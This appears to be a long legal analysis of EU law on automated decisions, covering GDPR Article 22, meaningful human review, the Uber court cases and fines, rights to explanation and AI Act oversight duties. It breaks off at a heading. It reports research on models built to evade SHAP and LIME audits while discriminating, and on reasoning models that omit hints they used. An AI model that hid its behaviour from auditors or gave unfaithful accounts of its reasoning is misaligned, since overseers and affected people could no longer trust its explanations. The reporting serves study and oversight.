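Critics argue that the Commission would make automated decisions the norm. EDRi (2026) objected that the bill moves Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), written on behalf of Austria's Chamber of Labour, likewise describes the current rule as a general ban that the Commission wants to abandon to make automated decisions easier. This structural objection is weaker against the Council's drafts, which keep the ban, but recital 38 would still make it easier to replace a human decision-maker.

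In October, the privacy group noyb criticized the article on AI, which it fears would let companies use almost any personal data. It also objected that the Commission had used a fast-track procedure without assessing the effects on fundamental rights.

*Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports that a European Trade Union Institute study concluded that the omnibus would weaken the data protection rights of all workers in the EU. Uber drivers have used the GDPR's right of access to their data to defend their rights at work. The omnibus would spell out when a company may refuse such a request as abusive. If companies used that power broadly, a suspended driver could find it harder to learn that software had made the decision, and so harder to challenge it under Article 22.

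## How much human involvement is enough?

Under the GDPR, a human can be involved in an automated decision before it takes effect or afterwards. If an employee takes part beforehand and has a real influence on the outcome, the decision is not solely automated and Article 22 does not apply. Otherwise the decision is solely automated and needs one of the permitted grounds, and the person affected can ask for human intervention afterwards under Article 22(3). Companies sometimes confuse the two kinds of involvement, for example when a platform accused of letting software suspend drivers replies that drivers can appeal.

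If no contract, law or consent allowed the software to suspend the driver without human involvement, the company breached Article 22 when it suspended them, and a later review can restore the account but not undo the breach. If an employee properly examined the case before the suspension, the driver has no right to a later review under Article 22(3), because that right applies only to solely automated decisions. A company that only just meets the threshold for human involvement therefore avoids both the prohibition and the safeguards.

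### What the reviewer must be able to do

The data protection authorities' 2018 guidelines require human oversight of a decision to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Routinely applying the machine's result without any influence on it does not count as oversight. Under the guidelines, controllers should also record how much human involvement there is, and at what stage, when they assess the risks of the processing.

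Reviewers can have formal authority that their organisation discourages them from using. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), gives an example from Poland. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three groups, which received different levels of support. Advisers could override the result, but they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients, many employees approved the notices without proper review because management set volume targets.

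The requirement to consider all relevant data means that a reviewer may have to look beyond what the software used. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft, describes a warehouse worker whom an algorithm flags as underperforming for clocking in late. A human assessor might quickly see that the worker had a dentist's appointment that day. In another example, a misplaced comma makes an ordinary amount look like fraud. The authority warns that a decision may still count as solely automated if assessors have no room to judge which information matters. Its final guidance of 23 July 2025 also requires assessors to consider factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*.

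*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) proposes four conditions for effective oversight. Two of them, the power to make a difference and enough knowledge of the situation, resemble the guidelines' criteria. The other two are self-control, which includes being able to stay attentive, and "fitting intentions", which means wanting to reduce the risks to the people affected. The guidelines don't cover motives, but these can matter. In one of the Dutch authority's examples, a firm that assesses insurance claims tells its assessors not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. A policyholder's lawyer could argue that this instruction takes away the assessors' authority to change the result.

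The EDPS also argues that a decision can be automated even when a human supervises the process. In 2017, police in Durham, England, began using a tool called HART that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool. Where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS proposes a "presumption of automation by default", under which the organisation should treat the system as if it were operating on its own and organise oversight accordingly. The paper does not claim to interpret the law, so a court would not have to apply this presumption under Article 22. But the presumption is close to the Court of Justice's reasoning in SCHUFA, where a score counted as a decision because lenders drew strongly on it.

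### Ten seconds per case

Suppose a lender's software recommends refusing certain loan applications, and an employee must confirm each refusal. She has ten seconds per case and approves 99 percent of the recommendations. In an eight-hour shift without breaks, she handles 2,880 cases and rejects the software's recommendation in about 29 of them. She is authorised to overrule the software and trained to assess loans.

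The approval rate alone does not show whether her review is meaningful. If the software is wrong in one case in a hundred, she may have found every error. If it is wrong in one case in twenty, 144 of the day's recommendations were wrong and she missed at least 115. The lender can tell which is true only if it knows from another source which recommendations were wrong. A higher override rate would not necessarily be reassuring either. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, warns that a system should not go into use if it needs frequent human intervention to work properly.

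The checklist includes better ways to find out, such as inserting artificial errors among the real cases and recording how many the staff catch and how quickly, provided that this harms no one. If the lender planted 50 bad recommendations in a week and the employee stopped 45, she would clearly be reading the files, whereas stopping only two would be good evidence that her approval is a formality. The checklist also suggests testing staff without the software's help, limiting the number of cases per shift and auditing a sample of decisions, for instance 10 percent. A lender with such records would find it much easier to defend its process, although the checklist is not a test of legal compliance.

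The ten seconds are a more serious problem than the 99 percent. The EDPS points out that the time a reviewer needs depends on the question. Checking whether a photograph shows a person driving is quick, while judging whether it shows a traffic offence takes longer. Ten seconds might therefore be enough to confirm that two photographs show the same number plate. But the lender's employee cannot read payslips or call an applicant in that time, so she cannot consider all the relevant data. Her refusals would probably still count as solely automated, however much authority she has. Reviews this short occur in practice. The EDPS mentions content moderators who have to assess flagged material within seconds.

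Neither the guidelines nor the Court of Justice has set a minimum review time or a maximum approval rate. A fixed number would be easy to enforce but also easy to satisfy by keeping each file open a little longer. Experiments on how well reviewers detect a machine's errors suggest that time alone would not be enough. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) notes that automation bias can be especially influential where the law relies on a human decision that a machine in fact directs.

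### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

Uber closed several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud without hearing their side, and the drivers lost a significant part of their income. They asked for the data and reasoning behind the closures. The GDPR requires a controller to provide additional information about solely automated decisions, so the Amsterdam courts had to decide whether a person at Uber had really reviewed the closures, as the company claimed.

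Uber replied that the software only flagged possible fraud and that a specialist team then made the decision. In 2021 the district court accepted this because the drivers had not disputed it. EU Law Analysis (2021) explained that in Dutch civil procedure, a statement counts as proven if the other side does not contest it. The first ruling is therefore of little use in judging whether Uber's review was meaningful.

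On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion. According to the case summary in WageIndicator's *April 2023*, Uber claimed that one or more members of its Risk team in Kraków had investigated every case manually. The court found that Uber had not shown this work to be much more than "a purely symbolic act". The court had no example of the team contacting a driver after a first warning and temporary block, and using the conversation to decide whether to close the account permanently. *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, a record kept by the EU agency Eurofound, confirms that the court rejected Uber's argument that there was a human in the loop.

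The court held that Uber had wrongly refused the information requests of three of the four drivers, according to *Uber judgment*, a note by the law firm BDK Advokati. For the fourth, there was not enough evidence of a wrongful refusal. Uber did not fully comply, and in October 2023 the district court ordered it to pay 584,000 euros in penalties, plus 4,000 euros for each further day, because it had not explained its decisions to dismiss two drivers, from the UK and Portugal. The penalty figure comes from the drivers' union ADCU, in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*.

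Uber lost because its evidence of human review was insufficient, so the ruling does not prove that its reviewers never changed anything. But it does show that a company relying on human review needs more than a job title and a statement that someone looked at the file. Records of what the reviewer examined, whom they contacted and how often they disagreed with the software would be far more convincing, and only the company can keep them. The court gave particular weight to contact with the driver, although Article 22 does not require a conversation before every decision.

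On the same day the court ruled against Ola, another ride-hailing company. Its drivers had asked for their "fraud probability score", their "earning profile" and information on how Ola allocated rides. According to the case summary in WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a central question was whether these involved decisions that significantly affected the drivers. In 2021 the district court had found that only the system's deductions from drivers' pay for rides it classified as invalid were solely automated decisions. The Court of Appeal also treated the fraud scores and the allocation of rides as automated decisions. A third ruling, also summarised by WageIndicator, concerned the systems Uber uses to match drivers with passengers and set prices. These systems make far too many small decisions for an employee to examine each one first, as an employee could with account closures.

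### Human intervention after the decision

If a controller relies on a contract or on consent, Article 22(3) requires it to give the person at least the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. The guidelines set much the same standard for this review as for human involvement before a decision. The reviewer must be able to change the decision and must thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything the person adds.

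That additional information is the main advantage of a later review. The Portuguese bank's analyst could not have known about the tenancy agreement when the software refused the deposit, but the customer can send it to her on Monday. The right to express a view is therefore of little use if no one reads the customer's message. The right to contest means that the analyst has to address the objection itself, for example that the landlord's account is new because the landlord has just changed banks. Running the same data through the model again does not count as human intervention.

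None of these rights guarantees a different result or an independent reviewer. Article 22(3) provides for human intervention "on the part of the controller", so the bank reviews its own decision. A customer who wants an outside opinion must complain to a data protection authority or go to court. The benefit of review also depends on what the reviewer can still change. Uber can reopen an account, but a bank cannot recover a flat that the landlord has let to someone else.

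People also need to know that they have this right. In a survey by the Dutch authority, nearly two in five Dutch residents did not know that they could ask for human intervention (PPC Land, *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, 2026). The guidelines recommend that the message announcing a decision include a link to an appeals process, a timescale and a named contact. If a company hides the appeal form in its terms and conditions, few people will contest its decisions, and the low number of appeals may wrongly suggest that the software makes few mistakes.

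### A month to answer

Article 12(3) sets the deadline for responding to requests under Articles 15 to 22, including a request for human intervention. The controller must tell the person what it has done "without undue delay" and within one month at most. It can take two more months if the complexity and number of the requests make this necessary, but it must tell the person about the extension and the reasons for it within the first month. If it refuses to act, it must explain why within a month and tell the person that they can complain or go to court.

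Software can suspend a driver in 50 milliseconds, but the company may take 30 days to reply to his challenge, roughly 50 million times as long. The GDPR does not pause the suspension while he waits, so he may lose a month's income even if the company eventually agrees with him. If the company extends the deadline, he could lose three months' income. He could ask a court for an interim order, but he would have to pay for that while he is not earning.

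The words "without undue delay" offer some protection because they make the month an outer limit, not a standard waiting time. Whether a delay is undue should depend partly on the harm that continues in the meantime and on how much work the review requires. If an analyst needs ten minutes to clear the landlord's account, the bank would struggle to justify leaving the request unopened for four weeks. But the GDPR sets no shorter limit for urgent cases, and a driver who challenges a two-week delay may have to wait much longer for a ruling.

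The possible extension favours heavily automated companies. A company that automates because it has many decisions to make may also receive many objections, and could cite their number as a reason for answering late. The European Data Protection Board's guidelines on the right of access limit this argument. Under them, a temporary surge of requests can justify an extension, but companies that handle large amounts of data are expected to be prepared for many requests. The EU's directive on gig work gives platforms a shorter limit of two weeks to answer workers who ask for a review.

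### Fines and other enforcement

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has twice fined a company for failing to provide the safeguards in Article 22(3). In June 2021 it fined Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the delivery company Glovo, 2.6 million euros. Foodinho's software scored riders and let those with high scores book shifts first, so riders with low scores could lose work. Among other failings, the company had no procedures that let riders obtain human intervention, express their view or contest a decision. A Milan court annulled the fine, but Italy's Court of Cassation overturned that judgment in September 2023.

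The second investigation followed press reports that Foodinho had deactivated a young rider's account, and sent him a message about it, after he died in a road accident during a delivery. In November 2024, the Garante fined the company 5 million euros for unlawfully processing the data of more than 35,000 riders. It again found that Foodinho used automated decisions without the safeguards in Article 22(3). It ordered the company to rewrite the messages sent to riders when their accounts are blocked and banned it from using their facial recognition data. The case is extreme, but any employee who had looked at the rider's file would have known not to send the message.

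In 2025 the Hamburg data protection authority fined a financial company 492,000 euros for not adequately explaining automated refusals to customers who asked about them. The company's software had refused several customers' credit card applications despite their good credit ratings. The fine was not for the use of automation as such, but the missing information also affects human review, because customers who do not know why they were refused have little to say to a reviewer.

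On 21 August 2026, the Dutch authority announced a far larger fine, 824,990,000 euros, against Uber. The case began in 2020, when a human rights organisation representing more than 170 French drivers complained to France's data protection authority, the CNIL. The Dutch authority took charge because Uber's main European establishment is in the Netherlands. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) explains that the case covered temporary deactivations for suspected fraud, and temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. PPC Land adds that they took place between 2018 and 2022, that Uber also failed to inform drivers adequately, and that the fine was about 1.85 percent of the company's 2025 worldwide turnover, when the maximum is 4 percent. Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said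 that a human being should have looked at the decisions first.

Uber has appealed, which suspends the fine. According to the privacy software company Dastra, Uber disputes that permanent deactivations were fully automated and argues that suspensions for suspected fraud were generally brief. The length of a suspension matters because Article 22 requires a significant effect. In 2021 the Amsterdam district court considered temporary blocks too minor to meet this requirement, but the authority stresses that drivers cannot earn anything while their accounts are blocked. Uber also told reporters that it now uses human review, lets drivers contest suspensions and no longer permanently deactivates accounts by automated means alone (DutchNews.nl, 2026).

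Uber says that it permanently deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe in 2021. That figure may help it argue that the fine is disproportionate, but it also suggests that human review would have taken little staff time. At an hour per case, one employee could have examined all 126 in little more than three weeks. There were probably more temporary suspensions. Even where passenger safety justifies suspending a driver at once, an employee could review the case within hours.

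Authorities and courts have also applied Article 22 outside gig work. In September 2025, the Austrian authority found that automated indicators of people's creditworthiness violated the article, PPC Land reports. In August 2026, a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks on customers before visiting their homes. A solar company has time for a human to review a credit check while it arranges the visit.

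A Dutch class action raises the harder question of how humans can oversee small decisions made in large numbers. In *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc* (Rechtspraak), a foundation claims that Uber breaches Article 22 by letting software decide which driver gets each ride and how much the driver earns from it, and that none of the exceptions applies. If the court agrees, Uber could not comply just by hiring a few reviewers, because passengers expect a car within minutes and a meaningful review of each offer would take longer than many of the rides.

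## What must be explained about an opaque system?

A reviewer needs to know why the software flagged a case, even when she has plenty of time. Suppose a ride-hailing company's software suspends a driver for suspected fraud and shows the reviewer only a score of 0.91. She can confirm the suspension because the score is high, which repeats the software's decision, or lift it because the driver has a clean record, which is a guess. If she can also see that the software flagged him because of eleven short trips with the same passenger, she can ask him about them, and may learn that he takes a neighbour to dialysis. The driver needs this detail too, because he cannot answer an accusation without knowing what it is.

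### The GDPR's information rights

Article 13 of the GDPR requires a controller to inform people when it collects data from them. Article 14 covers data it obtains elsewhere, as credit agencies usually do, and Article 15 lets people request information themselves. If the controller makes solely automated decisions under Article 22, all three require it to disclose this, give "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the significance and expected consequences for the person. The duty applies "at least in those cases", so a controller can explain other decisions too but is not clearly obliged to.

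Notices under Articles 13 and 14 normally come before any decision, so they can only describe the system in general terms. A request under Article 15 can come after a refusal, when there is a particular result to explain. For years, scholars disagreed about whether the controller then had to explain that result. The word "explanation" appears only in recital 71, which is not binding.

Goodman and Flaxman argued in 2016 that the GDPR would create a "right to explanation". Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied in 2017 that no such right existed. They pointed out that lawmakers had mentioned an explanation only in the preamble, and that Article 15 repeats the wording of the rules on advance notice, so Article 15 could hardly require more than a general description of the system. Selbst and Powles answered the same year that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their rights,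 including the right to contest a decision. On the narrower view, a lender could tell a rejected applicant that it considers income, payment history and address. On the broader view, it would also have to tell her that her address had counted against her.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) largely settled the argument in favour of the broader view. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused CK a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy. The data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic involved. The agency challenged the order in court, arguing that its trade secrets entitled it to tell her nothing more.

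The agency had told CK little beyond a score and the statement that it had given certain sociodemographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found this insufficient, and its ruling became final. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had done enough, even though it had told CK nothing more since. CK challenged that decision before Vienna's administrative court, which had to work out exactly what the agency was required to tell her.

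The Vienna court appointed an expert, who said that CK should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The agency should also give her a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The court had reason to want such checks, because the score the agency had sent to CK showed very good credit, while the assessment behind the refusal had treated her as unable to pay ten euros a month.

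The Court of Justice held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism works and of the result it produced for them. It relied mainly on the purpose of this information, which is to help people exercise their rights under Article 22(3) to express their view and contest the decision. They cannot do so properly without understanding the reasons for the decision. The controller must therefore explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, concisely and in plain language.

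Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible. If the Portuguese bank's refusal of the deposit falls under Article 22, the bank cannot satisfy the customer's request by printing the 3,000 answers behind the fraud score. It also cannot cite the model's complexity as a reason not to explain, since the Court held that complexity does not relieve a controller of this duty. The Court suggested that the Vienna judges could accept information on how far a change in CK's data would have led to a different result. For example, the agency might tell her that it would have rated her creditworthy if she had lived at her address two years longer.

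The agency also had to explain why the good score it had sent CK differed from the bad assessment the operator had used. But the Court did not adopt the expert's list. CK can check her own data under the general right of access, but she cannot directly check whether the agency's account of its calculation is true. The words "actually applied" forbid a made-up explanation, and usually only a court or an authority with access to the model can detect one.

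### Who weighs the trade secrets

Austrian law normally denied people access to information that would reveal a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR rules out such a provision, because access and secrecy must be balanced case by case and a member state cannot fix the outcome in advance. According to recital 63, protecting secrets should not lead to "a refusal to provide all information".

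A controller that wants to keep information secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies to other people's data, such as the comparison scores on the expert's list. In a dispute over the refused deposit, a judge could read the bank's full list of fraud signals in confidence and tell the customer only that the age of the landlord's account had been decisive.

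This solves much of the problem of deliberate secrecy, because a company can no longer refuse an explanation simply by calling its model a trade secret. But the process is slow. In CK's dispute, which concerned a contract worth 120 euros a year, more than five years passed between the Austrian ruling that CK was entitled to a better explanation and the Court's judgment on what that meant.

### Screening air passengers

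The Court had already considered opaque software in a case about air travel. Under the EU's 2016 directive on passenger name records (PNR), airlines send booking data, including names, itineraries, payment details and baggage information, to a passenger information unit in each member state. The units screen everyone on flights into and out of the EU for possible links to terrorism or serious crime, and member states may extend the screening to flights within the EU. A Belgian human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged the Belgian law that implemented the directive, and Belgium's Constitutional Court asked the Court of Justice whether the directive itself was valid.

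The software compares the bookings with databases of wanted people and objects. It can also apply "pre-determined criteria", which are patterns of behaviour meant to find suspects whom the police do not yet know. In its judgment of 21 June 2022, the CJEU cited European Commission figures showing that in 2018 and 2019, human reviewers found at least five out of six of the people identified by the software to be false positives.

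The Court upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly. It held that the word "pre-determined" rules out self-learning systems that can change the assessment process, including the criteria and their weights, without human intervention or review. A unit could therefore adopt a rule about passengers who pay cash for a one-way ticket on the day of departure, if the rule is specific and proportionate enough. But it could not let software add a new criterion on its own, such as choosing an aisle seat, and start flagging passengers who meet it.

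The Court's second objection concerned opacity. Because of the way artificial intelligence works, it might be impossible to understand why a program flagged a passenger. This could make the human review redundant and deprive the passenger of the effective remedy in court that Article 47 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees. In a discussion of automated border decisions, Verfassungsblog (2023) noted that the Court was also concerned about discrimination. A passenger who suspects that the program flagged him for his ethnic origin cannot prove it if nobody can tell why it flagged him.

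### Individual review of every match

Under the directive, an employee of the unit must individually review each hit "by non-automated means" before the unit passes it to the police or another competent authority. The CJEU made this duty more specific. The reviewer must look for false positives and discriminatory results, and the unit must not transfer a case if the reviewer finds nothing that could justify a reasonable suspicion. Member states must give reviewers clear rules and objective criteria, so that two officers with the same file should reach similar conclusions. The units must also document their reviews so that others can check whether the processing was lawful.

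The authority that receives the case cannot rely on the automated result alone to take a decision that seriously harms the passenger. If the human review and the automated result differ, the authority must prefer the human review where applicable. These rules are stricter than Article 22 of the GDPR, which lets some decisions take effect without prior human review.

The timetable makes this possible, because airlines send the data 24 to 48 hours before departure and again once boarding has closed, which often gives a reviewer hours for a case. Reviewers also handle only the cases that software has flagged. A unit still needs enough staff for these, and the Court insisted that the units have the necessary people and equipment.

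The passenger's right to information has two stages. While the authorities are handling the case, they need not reveal the criteria or the programs, but they must enable the passenger to understand how these work well enough to decide whether to go to court. In court, the judge and, unless state security is at stake, the passenger must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the programs work. A unit that relied on a model it could not explain would have difficulty meeting the requirements at both stages.

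### How far the passenger ruling reaches

The ban on self-learning systems depends on the word "pre-determined" in the PNR directive. The GDPR does not require credit scores or fraud models to use pre-determined criteria, so the ban does not extend to a bank that uses them. Even for passenger screening, Verfassungsblog (2023) called the ban's exact scope debatable, but considered it clear that the Court insists on meaningful human intervention.

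It is unclear how the Court's reasoning applies to models that learn from data once and then stay fixed. For example, engineers could train a model with 500 decision trees on past bookings, test it and use the same version for a year. The model would not change its own criteria, so the Court's first objection would not obviously apply. But it would be as hard to understand as a model that keeps learning, so the second objection would apply in full. If the Court was mainly worried about opacity, keeping the model fixed would not help much.

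The second objection also applies beyond the directive. Article 47 of the Charter protects anyone who goes to court over a right that EU law gives them, so an applicant for a visa or asylum could use the same argument against an authority that relied on an unexplainable risk score. But the Court wrote only that such technology "may" deprive people of a remedy. An authority could answer that its officer investigated independently and found enough evidence for a judge to review the decision.

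Disputes with companies can also involve Article 47. The Court referred to it in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* when discussing how much a judge may disclose. Neither judgment forbids companies to use opaque models. But a lender that cannot explain a solely automated refusal breaches Article 15, so lenders have a reason to choose a simpler model or to involve an employee with real influence on the outcome. The French Constitutional Council's 2018 limit on self-revising algorithms comes closer to a general ban, but it binds only public authorities.

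### The AI Act's right to explanation

If the lender involves such an employee, Article 22 no longer applies, and the special duty to explain the logic may no longer apply either. Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills this gap. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, someone affected by a decision can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies when a deployer takes the decision "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk AI systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

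The European Parliament added Article 86's right to an explanation late in the negotiations. In a legal opinion for Austria's social ministry, *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) note that the Court's SCHUFA ruling later removed much of the need for this right by widening Article 22 of the GDPR. They conclude that Article 86 still covers somewhat more, namely any use of a system's output that could substantially influence the decision. For example, a bank employee might read an applicant's payslips and then refuse the loan mainly because of a high-risk system's score. The employee's own judgment would probably take the refusal outside Article 22, but the applicant could still ask for an explanation under Article 86.

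The right covers only systems in the categories of Annex III to the Act, such as recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits, and excludes safety components of critical infrastructure. It would not help the customer whose deposit was refused, because the bank's fraud model is not a high-risk system. Other laws can also restrict the right. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so Article 15 of the GDPR remains the main source for solely automated decisions.

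A person also has to know that an AI system was involved. Article 26(11) requires deployers to tell people, but if a deployer stays silent, a rejected applicant may only suspect that one was used. Wendehorst and Dorffner argue that where there are objective signs of AI use, such as widespread use of these systems in the sector, the company should have to give some account of how it reached its decision. They also point out that the Act sets no specific fine for breaching Article 86. Each member state must set its own penalties, which could differ widely.

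### When Article 86 starts to apply

This summer's AI Omnibus makes Article 86's start date confusing. The omnibus is an adopted regulation, separate from the pending bill that would amend the GDPR. According to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the AI Act became generally applicable in August 2026 as planned, but the omnibus postponed the requirements for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a chapter that was not postponed, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026.

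However, the rule that classifies systems as high-risk has been postponed, and so has the duty to tell people about these systems. An applicant could argue that Article 86 only requires a system to be "listed in Annex III", and that the list already exists. The deployer would reply that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rule applies.

The amended transitional rule, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, supports the deployer. If a high-risk system was on the market or in use before the postponed rules start to apply, including any in use today, the Act covers its operators only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. People should therefore not count on Article 86 before December 2027, and a lender that keeps an older scoring system without significant changes may avoid it for longer. For systems intended for public authorities, the final deadline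 is 2 August 2030.

### What explanation methods can supply

All these rights depend on the company being able to find out why its model produced a result. For a complex model, engineers mostly use one of two approaches. Feature-based methods score how much each input contributed to the result. Counterfactual methods look for a change in the input that would have led to a different result, which is the kind of information the Court suggested for CK. Wachter and Mittelstadt, who had denied that the GDPR contains a right to explanation, proposed counterfactuals with Chris Russell in 2017 as a way to inform people without explaining the model's internal workings.

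An explanation is *faithful* if it correctly describes how the model reached its result. Feature-based explanations can be unfaithful even when their arithmetic is exact. SHAP, one of the most common methods, adds the facts of a case one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each fact raises the score. Suppose two simple fraud models use only the payment amount and the age of the payee's account, and the bank refuses any payment that scores above 0.7.

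| Facts about the payment | Score in model A | Score in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Old account, small amount | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| New account, small amount | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Old account, large amount | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| New account, large amount | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The deposit was a large payment to a new account, so both models give it 0.9 and the bank refuses it. That score is 0.8 higher than the score for a small payment to an old account, and in both models SHAP attributes 0.4 to each fact. But in model A, either a smaller payment or an older account would have been enough for the bank to accept the transfer, while in model B neither change alone would have made a difference. A customer who learns only that the two facts contributed equally cannot tell which model the bank uses, or whether it is worth sending a smaller amount.

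The problem is more general than this example. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2024) proves that for sufficiently complex models, SHAP and similar methods can do no better than random guessing at some questions about how the model would respond to a change. Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods in 2022 and found that they often differed on which features mattered most, so a company could pick whichever explanation looked best.

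Explanations could also be made deliberately misleading. In 2020, Slack and colleagues built models that discriminated by race but appeared harmless when examined with SHAP and a similar method, LIME. Both methods test a model on artificial cases that rarely resemble real people. The researchers' models detected those cases and produced unbiased results for them, while still discriminating by race in real cases.

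Counterfactuals are easier to verify. Anyone with access to the model can enter the changed facts and see whether the result changes, although this verifies the counterfactual only for that version of the model. A counterfactual would also distinguish model A from model B. But most refusals have many possible counterfactuals, and the company chooses which to report. If either a higher income or an address in another district would have secured a loan, the lender can mention the income and leave out the district, which might have revealed discrimination. The applicant would then receive a true explanation without learning her best ground for contesting the decision. In fraud cases, counterfactuals can also help criminals, who could learn that a payment of 900 euros would have been accepted and send that amount next time.

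A court-appointed expert could reduce these problems by testing thousands of variations, including ones the company would prefer not to mention. The procedure in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* makes this possible because the controller has to give the court the information it wants to keep secret. But such testing would be far too slow and expensive for every refused payment.

Companies may have a language model write the explanation, but its text can sound like a person's reasons without reflecting how the decision was made. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave two models questions with hints about the answer. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. Banks could face this problem soon if the Council's payment text, with its ten-second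 limit for giving reasons, becomes law. It would be safer for a bank to run a counterfactual through the fraud model first and use the language model only to put the confirmed result into plain words.

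## What human oversight does the AI Act require?

Article 14 of the AI Act regulates how companies build high-risk AI systems, whereas the GDPR gives rights to the person a decision affects. Providers must design these systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. From December 2027, this requirement will apply to new models that score loan applicants, whether or not an employee confirms each refusal. It will not apply to the fraud model that refused the 1,800-euro deposit.

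### Article 14 step by step

The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page shows that the 2026 amendment to the Act left the article unchanged. Oversight under Article 14 is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. These include risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse, and particularly risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy.

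Oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The Act therefore sets no minimum number of overseers or minimum time per case. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, where technically feasible, or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. For example, the provider of a credit-scoring system could hide the score until the lender's employee has entered her own assessment, or tell lenders to give each employee no more than 40 cases a day. Article 14 allows either type of measure or both, so a provider may try to leave most of the work to deployers.

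Paragraph 4 lists five things that the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". First, they must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do well enough to monitor it and notice faults. An overseer at a lender might need to know that the credit model is less reliable for freelancers, and to get a warning if refusals of freelancers double within a week. Second, overseers must be able to remain aware of automation bias. Third, they must be able to interpret the output correctly, for instance by knowing what a score of 0.62 means. Fourth, they must be able to decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Fifth, they must be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

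The duty concerning automation bias is weak. A provider could argue that a warning in the manual is enough, but an employee can know about the bias and still accept the computer's output. Paragraph 4 also covers only what overseers are able to do, and does not require anyone to look at a particular loan application. In Baum and Laux's terms, the overseer is a switch, who can step in while the process runs by itself.

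Paragraph 5 is the exception because it requires people to confirm a system's result before anyone acts on it. It covers remote biometric identification, which means recognising people from a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. If a stadium's system matches a visitor to a list of banned fans, the stadium may not act on the match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately confirmed it. If each of them independently confirms one false match in ten, only one in a hundred gets past both, but the second check adds nothing if the second person simply follows the first one's answer.

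EU or national law can waive this check in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if it considers the check disproportionate. Police and border agencies are likely to be among the main users of this technology, so the waiver could remove the check where mistakes have some of the worst consequences.

### What the deployer must do

Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisation must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a serious risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in financial services law. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before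 using a high-risk system at work.

The deployer otherwise decides how to organise its staff. The lender's employee who had ten seconds for each refusal may have the training and authority that Article 26 requires, but a regulator could argue that she lacks the necessary support. The deployer must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, if it controls them. These logs could help settle disputes like the one over Uber's reviewers in Kraków, but they record what the system did and may not show what the reviewer considered.

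A provider that breaches Article 14, or a deployer that breaches Article 26, can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts. The limit for breaching Article 22 of the GDPR is 20 million euros or 4 percent, and a lender could breach both laws.

### Why complying with one law is not enough

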